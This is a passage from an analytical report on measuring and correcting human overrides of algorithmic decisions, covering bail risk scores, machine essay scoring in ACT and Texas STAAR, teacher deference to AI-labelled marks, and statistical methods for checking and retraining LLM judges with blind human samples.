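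Few judges are as lenient as Cole. Suppose he had jailed 50 of his defendants and 125 of the other 950 had missed court. If he had released everyone, between 125 and 175 would have missed court, so between 45 and 95 of Reed's overrides were right. Her precision is between 22.5% and 47.5%. Researchers can narrow such a range by comparing many judges and projecting what a more lenient one would have seen, but they have to assume the projection is accurate.

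Angelova and colleagues developed quasi-experimental methods for outcomes that researchers can observe only in some cases. These methods rely on nearly random assignment, and the estimates are rougher when assignment is less random. Rittenhouse and colleagues could give only ranges for the racial gap among children at equal risk, because the county did not appear to assign calls to screeners at random.

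Even ideal random assignment measures only how accurate a judge's overrides are overall. It shows that about 70 of Reed's 200 overrides were right, but not which 70, so the court cannot use it to label individual cases for retraining the tool or to tell Reed which defendants she misjudged.

### Randomizing the score

Researchers in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomized whether the judge received the PSA's output in each case. Imai (2024) uses this trial in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* to compare decisions made with and without the PSA. A decision counts as correct if the judge requires cash bail from someone who would have misbehaved without that requirement, or doesn't require it and the person behaves. When the judge requires bail, the court never sees how the person would have behaved otherwise.

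The randomization gets around this. Let *q* be the share of defendants who would misbehave if released without bail. It is the same in both groups, apart from chance. Let *g* be the share whom the judge releases and who behave, and *f* the share whom the judge releases and who misbehave. The people who needed bail and got it are then *q* − *f*, so

accuracy = *g* + *q* − *f*

The value of *q* is unknown, but it cancels when researchers subtract one group's accuracy from the other's. Suppose that judges without the score release 700 of 1,000 defendants, of whom 70 misbehave, and judges with the score release 720 of 1,000, of whom 80 misbehave. Per thousand defendants, *g* − *f* is 630 − 70 = 560 in the first group and 640 − 80 = 560 in the second, so the score has led to 20 more releases without changing accuracy.

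The real trial also found no improvement in the accuracy of decisions on cash bail, possibly because the score changed few of them. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data, found that the score had little overall effect on decisions. It also suggested that the recommendations might be needlessly severe, unless the county considered missed court dates and new crimes very harmful. If the recommendations were needlessly severe, some overrides of strict ones were probably good.

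It is harder to tell from the trial whether the tool would do better alone, because the tool did not make the decisions in any group, and the outcome is again missing when it would have released somebody whom the judge held. *Triage Score* (2026), based on a randomized trial of the PSA in Utah, instead models how judges decide and estimates what would have happened under other decisions. The researchers could do this because they had the information available to judges at the time, including the written statements of why police had made the arrest. The method assumes that judges do not react to anything missing from the files, such as a defendant's manner in court. Overrides are much easier to evaluate when courts keep a full record of what the judge saw.

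### Should reviewers lose the power to override?

If a judge's overrides are no better than random, forbidding them loses no useful judgment, and people in similar positions get similar treatment. On Angelova and colleagues' figures, most judges' overrides are no better than random, and nine in ten judges would do better by following the algorithm. Judges are unlikely to improve with experience, because they never see what would have happened if they had released the people they jailed. Some of their choices also shift with the electoral calendar, which has nothing to do with the defendant. In Allegheny, the racial gap narrowed most where a default limited staff discretion. Rittenhouse and colleagues also compared 29 screeners and found that their racial gaps varied less after the tool was introduced.

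The case for discretion rests on what such averages leave out. When Allegheny's queries failed, they could distort many families' scores at once, usually in the same direction, and staff kept making decisions without knowing about the failure. If the score had been binding, staff would have screened out families whom caseworkers found to be in real need of help. A study of a tool in normal operation does not measure this protection. The score also covers only some of the decision's aims. The tool could not take into account that a child was already in custody. A judge who releases a defendant so that he can look after his children may count as mistaken on a test that measures only court appearances and new crimes.

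The two arguments concern different kinds of override, so a rule could treat each kind differently. The better judges seem to use facts that the algorithm lacks, and Allegheny's staff did well when they could consult the caller's account and the original records. A court could let a judge override whenever she names a fact that the score omits or gets wrong, and require a second judge's approval for any other override. This seems better than a complete ban, but a judge who wants to override can usually find some fact to name, so the court would have to check a sample of the stated facts against the files.

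Another option is to leave discretion only to judges with a good record, but a good record can be due to luck. If 100 equally skilled judges each made 50 overrides, with a true precision of 35%, the ten luckiest would appear to be right about 47% of the time, even if every outcome were visible. To avoid rewarding luck, a court would need several years of data rather than one, or a second set of cases on which to test the judges it had picked.

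Restricting overrides also removes evidence, as hiding drug alerts does. If Allegheny's staff had always followed the score, their decisions would not have revealed the fault. An organisation could still record some disagreements by having staff decide a small random share of cases without seeing the score. In bail, this would also provide outcomes for some people whom judges released but the tool would have recommended detaining.

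## Grading student work: settling differences between human and machine scores

No later event shows what mark an essay should have received, whereas a missed court date is some evidence about a judge's decision. Large testing programmes therefore have two raters score each essay. When their scores are far apart, a fixed rule determines who reads the essay next and whose score counts. In many programmes one of the raters is now a scoring engine, software trained on thousands of essays to predict the score a person would give.

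### Two scores and a third reader

ACT, which runs a US college admissions test, began using its scoring engine, CRASE, as one of the two raters on some of its writing tests in October 2022. Each rater scores the essay from 1 to 6 in four domains. *CRASE5® for ACT Writing Technical Report* (Wood, Nam and Li, 2026) describes how ACT combines the two scores in each domain. If they differ by no more than one point, ACT adds them to give a domain score from 2 to 12. If they differ by more, a third rater reads the essay, and that rater's score determines the domain score.

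Here is the rule applied to an invented essay, assuming that ACT doubles the third rater's score to fit the 12-point scale:

| Domain | Human | Engine | Third rater | Domain score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideas and analysis | 4 | 4 | not needed | 8 |
| Development and support | 4 | 3 | not needed | 7 |
| Organisation | 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Language use | 5 | 4 | not needed | 9 |

The engine's 2 for organisation had no effect on the result, because the third rater sided with the human and the rule removes large errors. The engine also scored development and language a point lower than the human did. The rule averages small errors like these, so nobody checked them, and each lowered the student's result by a point.

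Third readings should be rare. Wood and colleagues tested the current engine on 5,128 essays from 2020 and 2021 that two people had already scored. The engine gave the same score as a human rater in 70% to 73% of cases, depending on the domain and the rater, slightly more often than the two people matched each other (about 68%). It differed from a human rater by more than a point in only 0.4% to 0.6% of cases. Even if each of these large gaps fell in a different essay, no more than about 2% of essays would need a third rater.

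The small number of large gaps is weaker evidence of accuracy than it looks, because most essays score 3 or 4. For ideas and analysis, an engine that gave every essay a 4 without reading it would have come within a point of the first human rater on 84% of essays, but matched the rater exactly on only 39%, below ACT's minimum of 60%. The company would detect such an engine from its overall statistics, but most of the individual scores would count as agreement.

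Statistics can also reveal a consistent difference between human and machine scores that is too small to trigger a third reading. On one of the 11 essay questions in the test, the engine's average scores differed from the first human rater's by about a quarter of a point in every domain. ACT can return such questions to two human raters.

Another method, check scoring, uses the engine only to decide whether a second person should read the essay. If the human gives a 4 and the engine a 3, the student keeps the 4. Small machine errors therefore don't affect the student's score, but small human errors still do. In a research report for ETS, which runs the GRE graduate admissions test, Rupp, Bridgeman and a colleague (2017) argued that the engine's score should count.

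### When the machine marks first

Texas has no gap rule. Since December 2023, an engine has scored every written answer in the English-language versions of the state's school tests, known as STAAR, and people have read only some of them. (People score all the answers in Spanish.) Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the state chooses which answers people read:

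| Type of answer | Who decides the score |
|---|---|
| Fails a basic test, such as an essay of fewer than nine words | Nobody reads it, and it scores 0 |
| Drawn at random, about 10% of answers | Human reader |
| Contains unusual language or gets an unusual score | Expert reader |
| Engine's confidence is in the lowest 10% | Human reader |
| All others | Engine |

Readers do not see the engine's score, and their score is final however much the two differ. In spring 2024 the state scored 9.7 million reading and writing answers this way. About 28% of the final scores came from readers and the rest from the engine.

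An agency spokesperson quoted in Menchaca's *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year* (2026) said that scoring everything by hand would take four to five times as many people and cost another $15 million to $20 million a year. Florida also uses an engine to score most essays, according to the Florida Department of Education's *2025–26 B.E.S.T. Writing Assessments Fact Sheet* (2025).

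Low-confidence answers are a good place to look for errors. The engine performed poorly on them in 2024, which the agency took as a sign that it was sending the right ones to human scorers. But they are little help in estimating how often the engine is wrong when it is confident, which only the random sample can measure.

The agency also uses the readers' scores to change the system. During the 2024 tests, it retrained the engine on early scores from the random sample and rescored all the answers. It found that readers agreed closely with the engine on answers flagged for unfamiliar vocabulary, and it may stop sending those answers to readers.

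### What appeals can reveal

A school district can ask for a person to rescore an answer. Texas Education Agency's *Scoring Process for STAAR Constructed Responses* (2023) explains that the district pays a fee, which the state waives if the score changes. Menchaca reports that districts made 2,758 such requests for the reading tests in spring 2024, 21,620 in 2025 and 64,489 in 2026. The state raised more than 13,300 scores after the 2026 requests, or about one for every five requests. News-Journal's *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* gives a rate of 28% for 2025, when some of that year's requests were still under review. Districts may have become less selective as more of them learned about the process.

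The changes affected less than 0.5% of all written answers on the reading tests, according to San Angelo LIVE!'s *STAAR Rescoring Requests Spike After Schools Question Computer Grading* (2026). This figure is not an error rate, because districts appealed only about one score for every 50 of the more than 3.2 million students who took the tests, and the appeals don't show how many of the other scores were wrong.

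A successful appeal also does not prove that the first score was a mistake. The state does not lower scores on appeal, so a second reading can only help the student. On the ACT essays, two people gave different scores about 32% of the time, so the second score was higher in about 16% of cases. If Texas readers vary as much, about one appeal in six would succeed even if the original scores were neither too high nor too low on average. This comparison is rough because the tests use different scales, but the actual rate of one in five is not much higher.

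Computers had given 58% of the scores that went up, and people had given the other 42%. People decide only a little over a quarter of all scores, so their scores were overrepresented among those raised. They may make more mistakes than the engine, but they also get the borderline and unusual answers, and districts may not have appealed both kinds of score equally often.

Appeals also depend on a district noticing a doubtful score and being willing to risk the fee. Since December 2025, the state has automatically rescored essays when a student is within one point of the next performance level (Texas Education Agency, 2026), which helps students whose districts would not have appealed. Students who are just above a boundary because of a generous score are not automatically rescored, so this check also mainly catches scores that are too low.

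Some scoring faults are easier to find by looking at many answers to the same question. In late summer 2026, The Texas Tribune reported that about 27,200 students had gained credit on questions that ask for a number, a word or a short phrase. Content experts had found the problem in an annual review of answers that did not fit the original scoring rules. The agency's example was a student who types "ferst" for "first". It said its essay engine had not scored any of these answers.

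The review raised scores on 1.7% of more than 1.6 million tests, and five districts and nine schools received better ratings as a result. An expert looking at all the rejected answers to a question can see that the rule is too strict, which a school could not tell from a misspelt word on one student's paper.

### The same mark under two labels

People do all the rescoring in Texas, and they might change more or fewer scores if they knew which came from a computer. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, tested for this effect in a preregistered experiment with 1,339 Greek teachers.

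Each teacher saw one student's exercise with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were correct, so the fair mark was easy to work out. It was 8 in the harsh version, where four answers were correct, and 2 in the lenient version, where one was correct. The researchers randomly assigned teachers to be told that the 5 came from either a human colleague or an AI grading system. Each teacher then entered their own mark.

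The researchers measured the "grading fairness gap", the distance between the teacher's mark and the fair one. If the fair mark is 8 and the teacher gives 6, the gap is 2. The suggested mark was always three points off, so a teacher who kept it had a gap of 3. The measure does not compare groups of students, although it has also been described as an "equity gap".

| Version | Average gap, "colleague" label | Average gap, "AI" label |
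|---|---|---|
| Harsh (fair mark 8) | 1.38 | 1.58 |
| Lenient (fair mark 2) | 1.93 | 1.81 |

Teachers' changes made the marks more accurate on average in all four groups, removing about half of the error in the harsh mark and a little over a third of the error in the lenient one. But teachers corrected the harsh mark less when they thought it came from an AI. The reported difference of 22%, or 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50), comes from a statistical model that adjusts for teachers' characteristics. The unadjusted difference in the table is 0.20 points, or 14%.

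The averages don't show how many teachers accepted the AI's mark, so the 22% does not mean that 22% more did. If every teacher had either kept the 5 or given the fair 8, about 46% would have kept the 5 under the colleague label and 53% under the AI label. The same averages could also arise if most teachers raised the mark, but by slightly less when they thought an AI had given it.

The label made no statistically significant difference for the lenient mark. Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans* describes the result more generally than this finding supports. The evidence that the label matters only for harsh marks is also limited, because the confidence interval for the lenient version (−0.63 to 0.41) includes an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. However, Goulas and colleagues report a significant difference between the two versions when they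 analyse them together.

It is unclear why the label mattered. Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers let a harsh AI's mark stand because they saw the AI as competent and responsible. But teachers rated the human grader as more able than the AI in both versions, which is hard to reconcile with this explanation. Teachers gave these ratings after entering their own marks, so the ratings may partly reflect the marking they had just done. On average, the teachers were also somewhat unwilling to let AI grade (−1.0 on a scale from −5 to 5).

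The task was simpler than real grading. Teachers had the correct and incorrect answers marked for them, and no student received the result. Teachers who are unsure of the right mark might defer more to an AI or rely more on their own judgment.

### Whose errors the log would show

If the effect holds in real grading, strong students may lose the most. *学术评判中，“AI考官”能被委以重任吗* (2026), a report in the Chinese newspaper *Science and Technology Daily*, describes OpRaise, a study led by the University of Cambridge in which three recent LLMs marked 761 undergraduate essays. The LLMs tended to give middling marks, a few points too low for excellent work and too high for weak work. Their errors on excellent work were therefore usually harsh, and the Greek teachers corrected harsh errors less under the AI label. The errors in OpRaise were much smaller than three points out of ten, though, and might be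 harder to notice under any label.

The label also affects what an organisation can learn from overrides. Suppose the foundation that pays for wells has a tool and a junior colleague, and each wrongly rejects the same 100 good applications. If reviewers overrode 54 of the colleague's rejections and 47 of the tool's, the tool would look more accurate in the log, even though both made the same mistakes. Training a new tool on the corrected verdicts would also preserve more of the old tool's errors than of the colleague's.

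Elsewhere, the AI label could make a tool look worse than it is. Staff and students in OpRaise could barely distinguish AI feedback from human feedback of the same length, but they approved of the AI feedback less once they knew its source. Approving of feedback differs from changing a mark, but if reviewers reacted similarly to verdicts, they would override good ones. The override rate would then partly measure reviewers' opinion of AI, and it could change after a news story about a scoring error even if the tool stayed the same.

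A foundation could estimate the size of this effect by taking a random sample of the tool's and the colleague's verdicts, hiding who or what made each one, and comparing the override rates with those for labelled verdicts. To measure the tool's accuracy, it would do better to copy Texas's blind readings of a random sample, because labels can't influence them.

The Greek experiment cannot show whether the AI label can improve grading, because every suggested mark was wrong. The same deference would improve grading if it stopped teachers from changing correct marks. In *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2025) have registered another trial with both good and bad AI advice to test whether context and explanations help teachers tell them apart.

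## Correcting language-model judges: using disagreements to measure and retrain them

Texas uses its readers' scores both to check its scoring engine and to retrain it. Software companies do the same with LLM judges, which evaluate texts or the outputs of other AI systems. A company with a busy chatbot cannot have people read every reply, so a judge grades the replies and people check some of the grades. Developers then use the judge's verdicts to compare versions of the product or to block bad replies, so a flaw in the judge can affect thousands of decisions before anyone notices it.

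### What a judge returns

An LLM judge receives a text and a rubric, a written description of what counts as good. It usually returns a label, such as "pass" or "fail", and a short reason. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes judges that Netflix tested on sentences telling viewers why they might like a title, for example that it is a holiday romance similar to one they have watched. A language model wrote hundreds of thousands of these sentences a week during the tests. Three judges each check one compulsory criterion. If a sentence fails, the system sends the judge's reason to the writing model, which tries again up to three times before the system drops the sentence. If a judge correctly fails a sentence but gives the wrong reason, the writing model tries to repair something that was fine.

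People can correct a judge by replacing the label, writing a better reason or changing the rubric. They can also make narrower corrections. *Glassbox* (Nowak, Bickov and colleagues, 2026) presents a chat system that shows a model's stated reasoning as a map of claims. LLM judges vote on each map, and the model revises maps that fail. The user can then change a single claim. In the demonstration, a researcher asks whether to accept another request to review a paper. When she raises the system's confidence that she has time from 0.60 to 0.90, support for accepting rises from 40% to 52%. Users can also see the judges' votes, but Nowak and colleagues have not yet compared the judges with human raters.

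### How grading changes the criteria

*Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) describes EvalGen, a research prototype that lets people set criteria and correct judges in one sitting. The user starts with a set of outputs from an LLM. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and then writes several candidate checks for each one. A check is either a short program or a set of instructions for an LLM judge. While the software runs the candidates, the user marks individual outputs as good or bad. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches those marks.

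In one test, the outputs were 100 product descriptions, 49 of them bad. EvalGen used 16 graded descriptions to select four checks, which together caught 73% of the bad ones. An earlier, fully automatic tool used nine checks and caught 49%. Each set of checks also wrongly rejected 39% of the good descriptions.

Shankar and colleagues then watched nine developers use EvalGen on a model that picked out well-known people and things from tweets. The developers needed criteria to grade the outputs, but grading changed those criteria, an effect the researchers call criteria drift. Five developers wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of mistakes, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but later decided it was enough for most items to be proper nouns. One developer gave bad grades to outputs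 they did not think were bad, to stay consistent with their earlier grades.

A study of nine volunteers with up to 40 minutes each cannot show how common drift is, but drift causes problems wherever it occurs. If a reviewer's first 50 labels follow the strict rule and the next 50 follow the looser one, a judge that applies one rule throughout cannot match them all, and some of its apparent errors come from the change of rule. The reviewer should regrade the early cases. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever settle completely, because new outputs raise new questions. Drift can also raise a model's pass rate without any improvement in its outputs, when people loosen a criterion to fit what the model usually produces.

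### Corrections as examples

Commercial tools have since made such corrections routine. According to LangChain's *Introducing Align Evals* (2025), customers often complained that their evaluation scores did not match what a person on their team would say. LangChain responded with a feature in which an expert labels some outputs and the developer runs the judge on the same outputs to see how often the two agree. LangChain recommends starting with at least 20 labelled examples.

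The simplest way to use a correction is to put it in the judge's prompt. LangChain can insert corrected cases along with the reviewer's explanations. By default it inserts five, chosen at random if there are more. *LLM-Judge ↔ Human Alignment*, the manual for the labelling tool Potato, describes a similar function. When the judge grades a case, Potato leaves any correction of that case out of the prompt. Otherwise the judge could copy the answer, and its measured agreement with people would rise without any improvement on new cases.

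Random selection often leaves out a correction that is relevant to the new case. Suppose the foundation that pays for wells has stored 100 corrections, and one of them explains that a council's promise to pay a mechanic counts as a repair plan. That correction would appear in only 5% of the judge's prompts. MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)* describes a method that instead retrieves the stored examples most relevant to the new case. The method also turns reviewers' explanations into general guidelines and includes them in every prompt. If the criteria change, the developer can remove what the judge learned from outdated feedback.

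A judge shown only examples where it was too lenient may become too strict. MLflow's *Judge Alignment* recommends including at least 30% positive and 30% negative examples.

Suppliers' figures for the benefits should be read with caution because they measure different things. In *Align LLM judges with human feedback*, Databricks promises 30–50% better agreement with people, while MLflow promises 30–50% fewer false positives and negatives. If a judge agrees with people 80% of the time, halving its errors would raise agreement to 90%, a relative gain of 12.5%. A relative gain of 30% would require 104% agreement, which is impossible. Neither page describes the tests behind its figure.

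Databricks says that human grades on ten cases can be enough to correct a judge reasonably well, and that 50 to 100 work better. A team also needs enough cases to test the corrected judge. If a judge agrees with an expert on 16 of 20 cases before a change and 18 afterwards, the two-case improvement may be luck. LangChain warns of overfitting, where a developer adjusts the prompt until it suits the labelled examples but not new ones. The team should therefore test the judge on cases that nobody used to correct it.

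### Corrections as material for a new rubric

A rule in the rubric applies to every case, so it can do more than an example. LangChain suggests sorting disagreements into common types of failure and writing an instruction for each. Kong and colleagues automated this work with a procedure they call Reasoning-Aligned Rubric Tuning (RART). They started with about 900 recommendation sentences that people had labelled, 54% of them as fails, and raters had written a reason for every fail. For each criterion, RART works as follows:

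1. The judge applies the current rubric to a training set and a validation set, and returns a label and a reason for each sentence.
2. The software scores the judge on the validation set and keeps the rubric if it is the best so far. It stops if every measure is good enough.
3. It collects the training cases in which the judge and the human gave different labels.
4. A second LLM, the meta-judge, looks at the cases that both the judge and the human failed and compares their reasons. If the reasons differ, the case joins the list of errors.
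5. Another LLM, the reflector, reads the rubric and the errors and writes a new rubric. The process then returns to step 1, up to a fixed number of rounds, and the best rubric wins.

The score in step 2 combines three measures. Specificity is the share of bad sentences that the judge fails, recall is the share of good sentences that it passes, and reasoning agreement is the share of bad sentences that it fails for the same reason as the human. Specificity counts three times as much as either of the others, because viewers see a bad sentence that the judge passes, while the system can rewrite a good one that the judge fails.

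In an invented example, the judge reviews 100 bad sentences and 100 good ones. It fails 80 of the bad ones, 60 of them for the right reason, and passes 90 of the good ones. Its score is 3 × 0.80 + 0.90 + 0.60 = 3.9. The judge gets 30 labels wrong, but the reflector would receive 50 errors, because the judge also failed 20 bad sentences for the wrong reason. RART does not compare reasons for sentences that both sides passed, so a judge that passes a good sentence for a bad reason goes uncorrected.

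Kong and colleagues compared RART with an otherwise identical procedure that used only wrong labels. On the first criterion, RART improved specificity more but rejected more good sentences. On the second, the original rubric was already nearly perfect and the methods did equally well. The difference was clearest on the third, where the label-only procedure made specificity and reasoning agreement worse in every round and so returned essentially the original rubric. RART improved both measures and slightly raised recall.

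This is promising evidence from a small test. The researchers repeated the comparison eight times by reshuffling the same sentences, so the results are not independent and the significance tests probably make them look more certain than they are. RART also gives the reflector more cases to learn from, which may explain part of the gain. The meta-judge matched trained raters on 98.6% of 300 pairs of reasons, but the researchers do not report how many pairs differed in meaning. If very few did, a program that always answered "agree" would also score well. Netflix also ran a five-week trial with tens of millions of viewers, but it compared recommendation sentences with no sentences, so it does not show whether RART helped.

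After tuning, people continued to rate about 300 sentences a week, with at least three raters for each. The system raises an alert if the judge scores more than two standard deviations below the average rater, and it raised none during the trial. This test is lenient when raters disagree. For example, if three raters had a specificity of 0.95, 0.90 and 0.70, a judge with 0.65 would not set off the alert. By reading the sentences, raters also found problems that the scores did not reveal, such as comparisons between stand-up specials that shared tags but came from very different cultural contexts, and sentences that met every criterion but were still confusing. When such a problem recurs, Netflix's experts revise the guidelines that the raters and the judge share.

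### Corrections as training data

A developer can also use corrections to train a model instead of changing its instructions. Kong and colleagues suggest training the judge on raters' written reasons, or using the judge to train the model that writes the sentences.

The shopping platform Taobao has used LLM judges to help select training data. *RecGPT Technical Report* (2025) describes a model that infers shoppers' interests from their past behaviour. The team generated 90,000 examples with another LLM, and manual curation reduced them to 19,000. In the next stage, the model produced its own examples, and people and LLM judges selected 21,100 of them for further training. If a judge wrongly approves a certain kind of example, the next model is trained on those examples.

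Training on corrections is also harder to reverse. A developer can delete a misleading example from a prompt in a minute, but removing its influence from a trained model generally requires retraining it. It makes sense to try a correction in the prompt or rubric first, and to train on it only when reviewers are sure of the rule behind it.

### Measuring a judge with a blind sample

Correcting individual verdicts does not tell a company how good its product is. Suppose a judge passes 80% of 10,000 outputs. With so many outputs, the standard error, the typical size of the error due to chance, is only 0.4 percentage points. But the pass rate may still be far too high if the judge is lenient. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that a small set of human labels gives a noisy estimate, while a large set of judge labels gives a biased one.

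The company can combine them. People grade a random 200 of the outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts. In 30 cases they fail an output that the judge passed, and in 10 they pass one that it failed. On balance the judge was too generous in 20 of 200 cases, so the corrected pass rate is

0.80 + (10 − 30)/200 = 0.70

This is the basic form of prediction-powered inference, which uses a small labelled sample to correct predictions on a large unlabelled one. Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), and researchers have since applied it widely to AI evaluation.

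The correction removes the bias, but it is estimated from only 200 cases. Each case counts as +1 if only the human passed the output, −1 if only the judge did, and 0 if they agreed. These values average −0.10 and their squares average 40/200 = 0.20, so their variance is 0.20 − 0.10² = 0.19. Dividing by 200 and adding the variance of the judge's pass rate (0.16/10,000) gives about 0.00097. The square root is the standard error of the corrected pass rate, 0.031, or 3.1 percentage points.

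The 200 human grades alone would have given nearly as precise an estimate. If people passed 140 of the 200, their pass rate is also 70%, the variance of the grades is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, and the standard error is 3.2 points. The judge helps only to the extent that the differences between judge and human vary less than the human grades do, and their variance of 0.19 is only slightly below 0.21. Adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts improves precision about as much as adding 17 human grades would.

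A judge that disagreed with people less often would be far more useful:

| Disagreements in 200 blind grades | Corrected pass rate | Standard error, human grades only | Standard error with the judge | Human grades needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 (30 too generous, 10 too strict) | 70% | 3.2 points | 3.1 points | 217 |
| 8 (6 too generous, 2 too strict) | 78% | 2.9 points | 1.5 points | about 800 |

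High agreement with people doesn't show that a judge is useful if nearly all the outputs are good. If people would pass 95% of outputs, a judge that passed everything would agree with them 95% of the time without distinguishing good outputs from bad ones.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the judge gets. The estimate becomes

human pass rate in the sample + *w* × (judge's pass rate overall − judge's pass rate in the sample)

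Setting *w* = 1 gives the basic method, and setting *w* = 0 ignores the judge. In the first example, the best weight is about 0.55, which lowers the standard error to 2.8 points, as good as about 260 human grades. This gain is worthwhile but modest for 10,000 verdicts.

*The RAT* (2026) reports a similar result with a different statistical model and real data. Its LLM judge approved too many bad answers, and adding 5,000 of the judge's labels to 200 human labels narrowed the uncertainty interval only from 9.4 points to 8.0. About 76 more human labels would have done the same, assuming the interval's width shrinks with the square root of the number of labels.

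The 200 cases must be a random sample. If people grade only outputs that look suspicious, they will overestimate the error rate, and the correction will be too large. Netflix's weekly sample over-represents new titles, so anyone using it to estimate an overall pass rate would first have to weight the cases.

### Why ordinary overrides cannot replace it

A company may already have thousands of overrides from reviewers who saw the judge's verdicts, and it would be cheaper to use those. But a reviewer who has seen a verdict may accept it when she would have decided otherwise alone. Suppose that happens in half of the 40 disagreements:

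| | Blind graders | Reviewers who saw the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed, person failed | 30 | 15 |
| Judge failed, person passed | 10 | 5 |
| Corrected pass rate | 70% | 75% |
| Standard error | 3.1 points | 2.2 points |

The second estimate is five points too high, but it looks more precise because deference reduces the number of disagreements. If reviewers accepted everything, the company would get the judge's original 80% back with almost no apparent uncertainty. Collecting more overrides would not help, since 10,000 of them would give a very precise estimate of 75%. To adjust for deference, the company must know how often reviewers defer, and it needs a blind sample to find that out.

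Some tools make this mistake easy. Potato can show the judge's verdict and reasoning beside the box for the human's label, with an "Accept" button and a running measure of agreement. This makes corrections convenient to collect, but the agreement will partly reflect the judge's influence. According to MLflow, people can give feedback before or after the judge does, and the order doesn't matter. That is true for the software, which only needs both labels, but labels from people who have seen the verdict favour the original judge in a before-and-after comparison.

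A blind check can be small. In *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), raters scored the reasoning behind 170 forecasts without seeing the judge's scores or the names of the models that wrote it. Their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.42 points on a five-point scale.

### When most reviewers keep the label

In *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025, revised 2026), Mishra, Sharma and colleagues published a dataset for training models to answer questions when their sources conflict. A committee of LLMs sorted 943 examples into five types, such as "outdated information" and "conflicting opinions". Two reviewers then checked each example. They saw the committee's label and could keep or replace it.

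| | Second reviewer kept the label | Second reviewer changed it |
|---|---|---|
| First reviewer kept the label | 772 | 29 |
| First reviewer changed it | 123 | 19 |

The reviewers made the same choice, keep or change, in 791 of the 943 cases (84%). Much of that agreement would have occurred by chance, because both reviewers kept most labels. Cohen's kappa takes this into account. It is

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

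The first reviewer kept 84.9% of the labels and the second kept 94.9%. If they had chosen independently at those rates, both would have kept the label in 80.6% of cases and both would have changed it in 0.8%, for a chance agreement of 81.4%. Kappa is therefore (0.839 − 0.814) / (1 − 0.814), or 0.13, which means the reviewers' agreement was only 13% of the way from chance to perfect.

Mishra, Sharma and colleagues reasonably say that kappa was low because one answer dominated. When reviewers nearly always keep the label, a few differences are enough to lower kappa, so the low figure does not show that they were careless. But a change by one reviewer was a poor guide to what the other would do, since both changed the label in only 19 of the 171 cases where at least one did.

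Agreement on the label itself looks much better, at 83% with a kappa of 0.77, but in 772 of those 787 agreements both reviewers had kept the label on the screen. They chose the same new label in only 15. The kappa would be good evidence if the reviewers had worked blind. Because they could see the committee's label, nobody can tell how much of their agreement comes from the committee being right and how much from both reviewers deferring to it.

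In a separate screening of examples for the test set, the second reviewer saw the first reviewer's complete assessment, and kappa on the type of conflict rose to 0.92. The comparison is not clean because the examples and reviewers were different, but the researchers themselves describe the 0.92 as a measure of "verification consistency".

The reviewers' changes did not alter the committee's published labels, even for the 15 examples where both reviewers chose the same replacement.

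### Confirmation bias in checking AI answers

Reviewers might be expected to do better if they investigated an answer properly before accepting it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (*Confirmation bias*, 2025) tested this in two experiments on scalable oversight, the search for ways people can check AI systems that know more than they do. The researchers had told participants that the AI was usually correct, so confirmation bias would work in its favour.

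In the first experiment, 192 people each answered four difficult questions with two possible answers, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They recorded a first guess, questioned an older OpenAI chatbot for as long as they liked, and could then change their answer. The researchers chose the questions so that the chatbot's direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four questions. Half the participants first read AI-written arguments for both answers.

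Talking to the chatbot raised participants' accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but the chatbot alone would have scored 75%. Participants got the right answer in 37.5% of the cases in which the chatbot was wrong (72 of 192). Their overall accuracy implies that they rejected its answer in about 18% of the cases in which it was right. They therefore rejected wrong answers at about twice the rate of right ones, but they needed to do so at three times the rate to improve on a tool with 75% accuracy.

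Their success in the 72 cases was also less impressive than it first appears. In 20 of them, the chatbot argued for the right answer during the conversation, although it had given the wrong one when the researchers asked it directly. In 40 others, participants drew out contradictions, pieced together the answer from several replies, or both, which is closer to what a company would want from someone checking a judge.

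In an exploratory analysis, reading both arguments made people more accurate when the chatbot was wrong, but overall accuracy did not clearly improve (73% with the arguments and 69% without). People who had read both arguments were worse at estimating how likely they were to be right. The chance of a £6 bonus for good questioning made no detectable difference.

These results do not fully fit the paper's title. Someone who accepted every answer would have beaten the average participant, so too much trust was not the only problem. The second experiment is better evidence of confirmation bias. Participants read long answers from GPT-4 and researched them online, and one group also received GPT-4's guidance on how to research them. Both groups became more confident in the answers, even when they were wrong.

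This is a reason for a company that corrects its judge with human labels not to rely on reviewers' confidence. A reviewer who sees a verdict, spends ten minutes looking for evidence and says she is certain may have found mostly evidence that supports the verdict. Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed earlier experiments in which people using AI had outperformed both the AI and people working alone. They concluded that participants had probably benefited from knowledge the models lacked. That advantage shrinks as models' knowledge grows, but it should last longer where the reviewer knows something private, such as what the company's customers complain about.

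### When neither side is wrong

Some disagreements remain even after careful blind review. All nine developers in the EvalGen study wanted a rule against hashtags in the output. One wanted the model to ignore "#Nike" if it appeared in a tweet, while another wanted the model to report "Nike" without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both developers the same check, which looked for the "#" character. The check matched the second developer's grades but not the first's, although neither developer had made a mistake.

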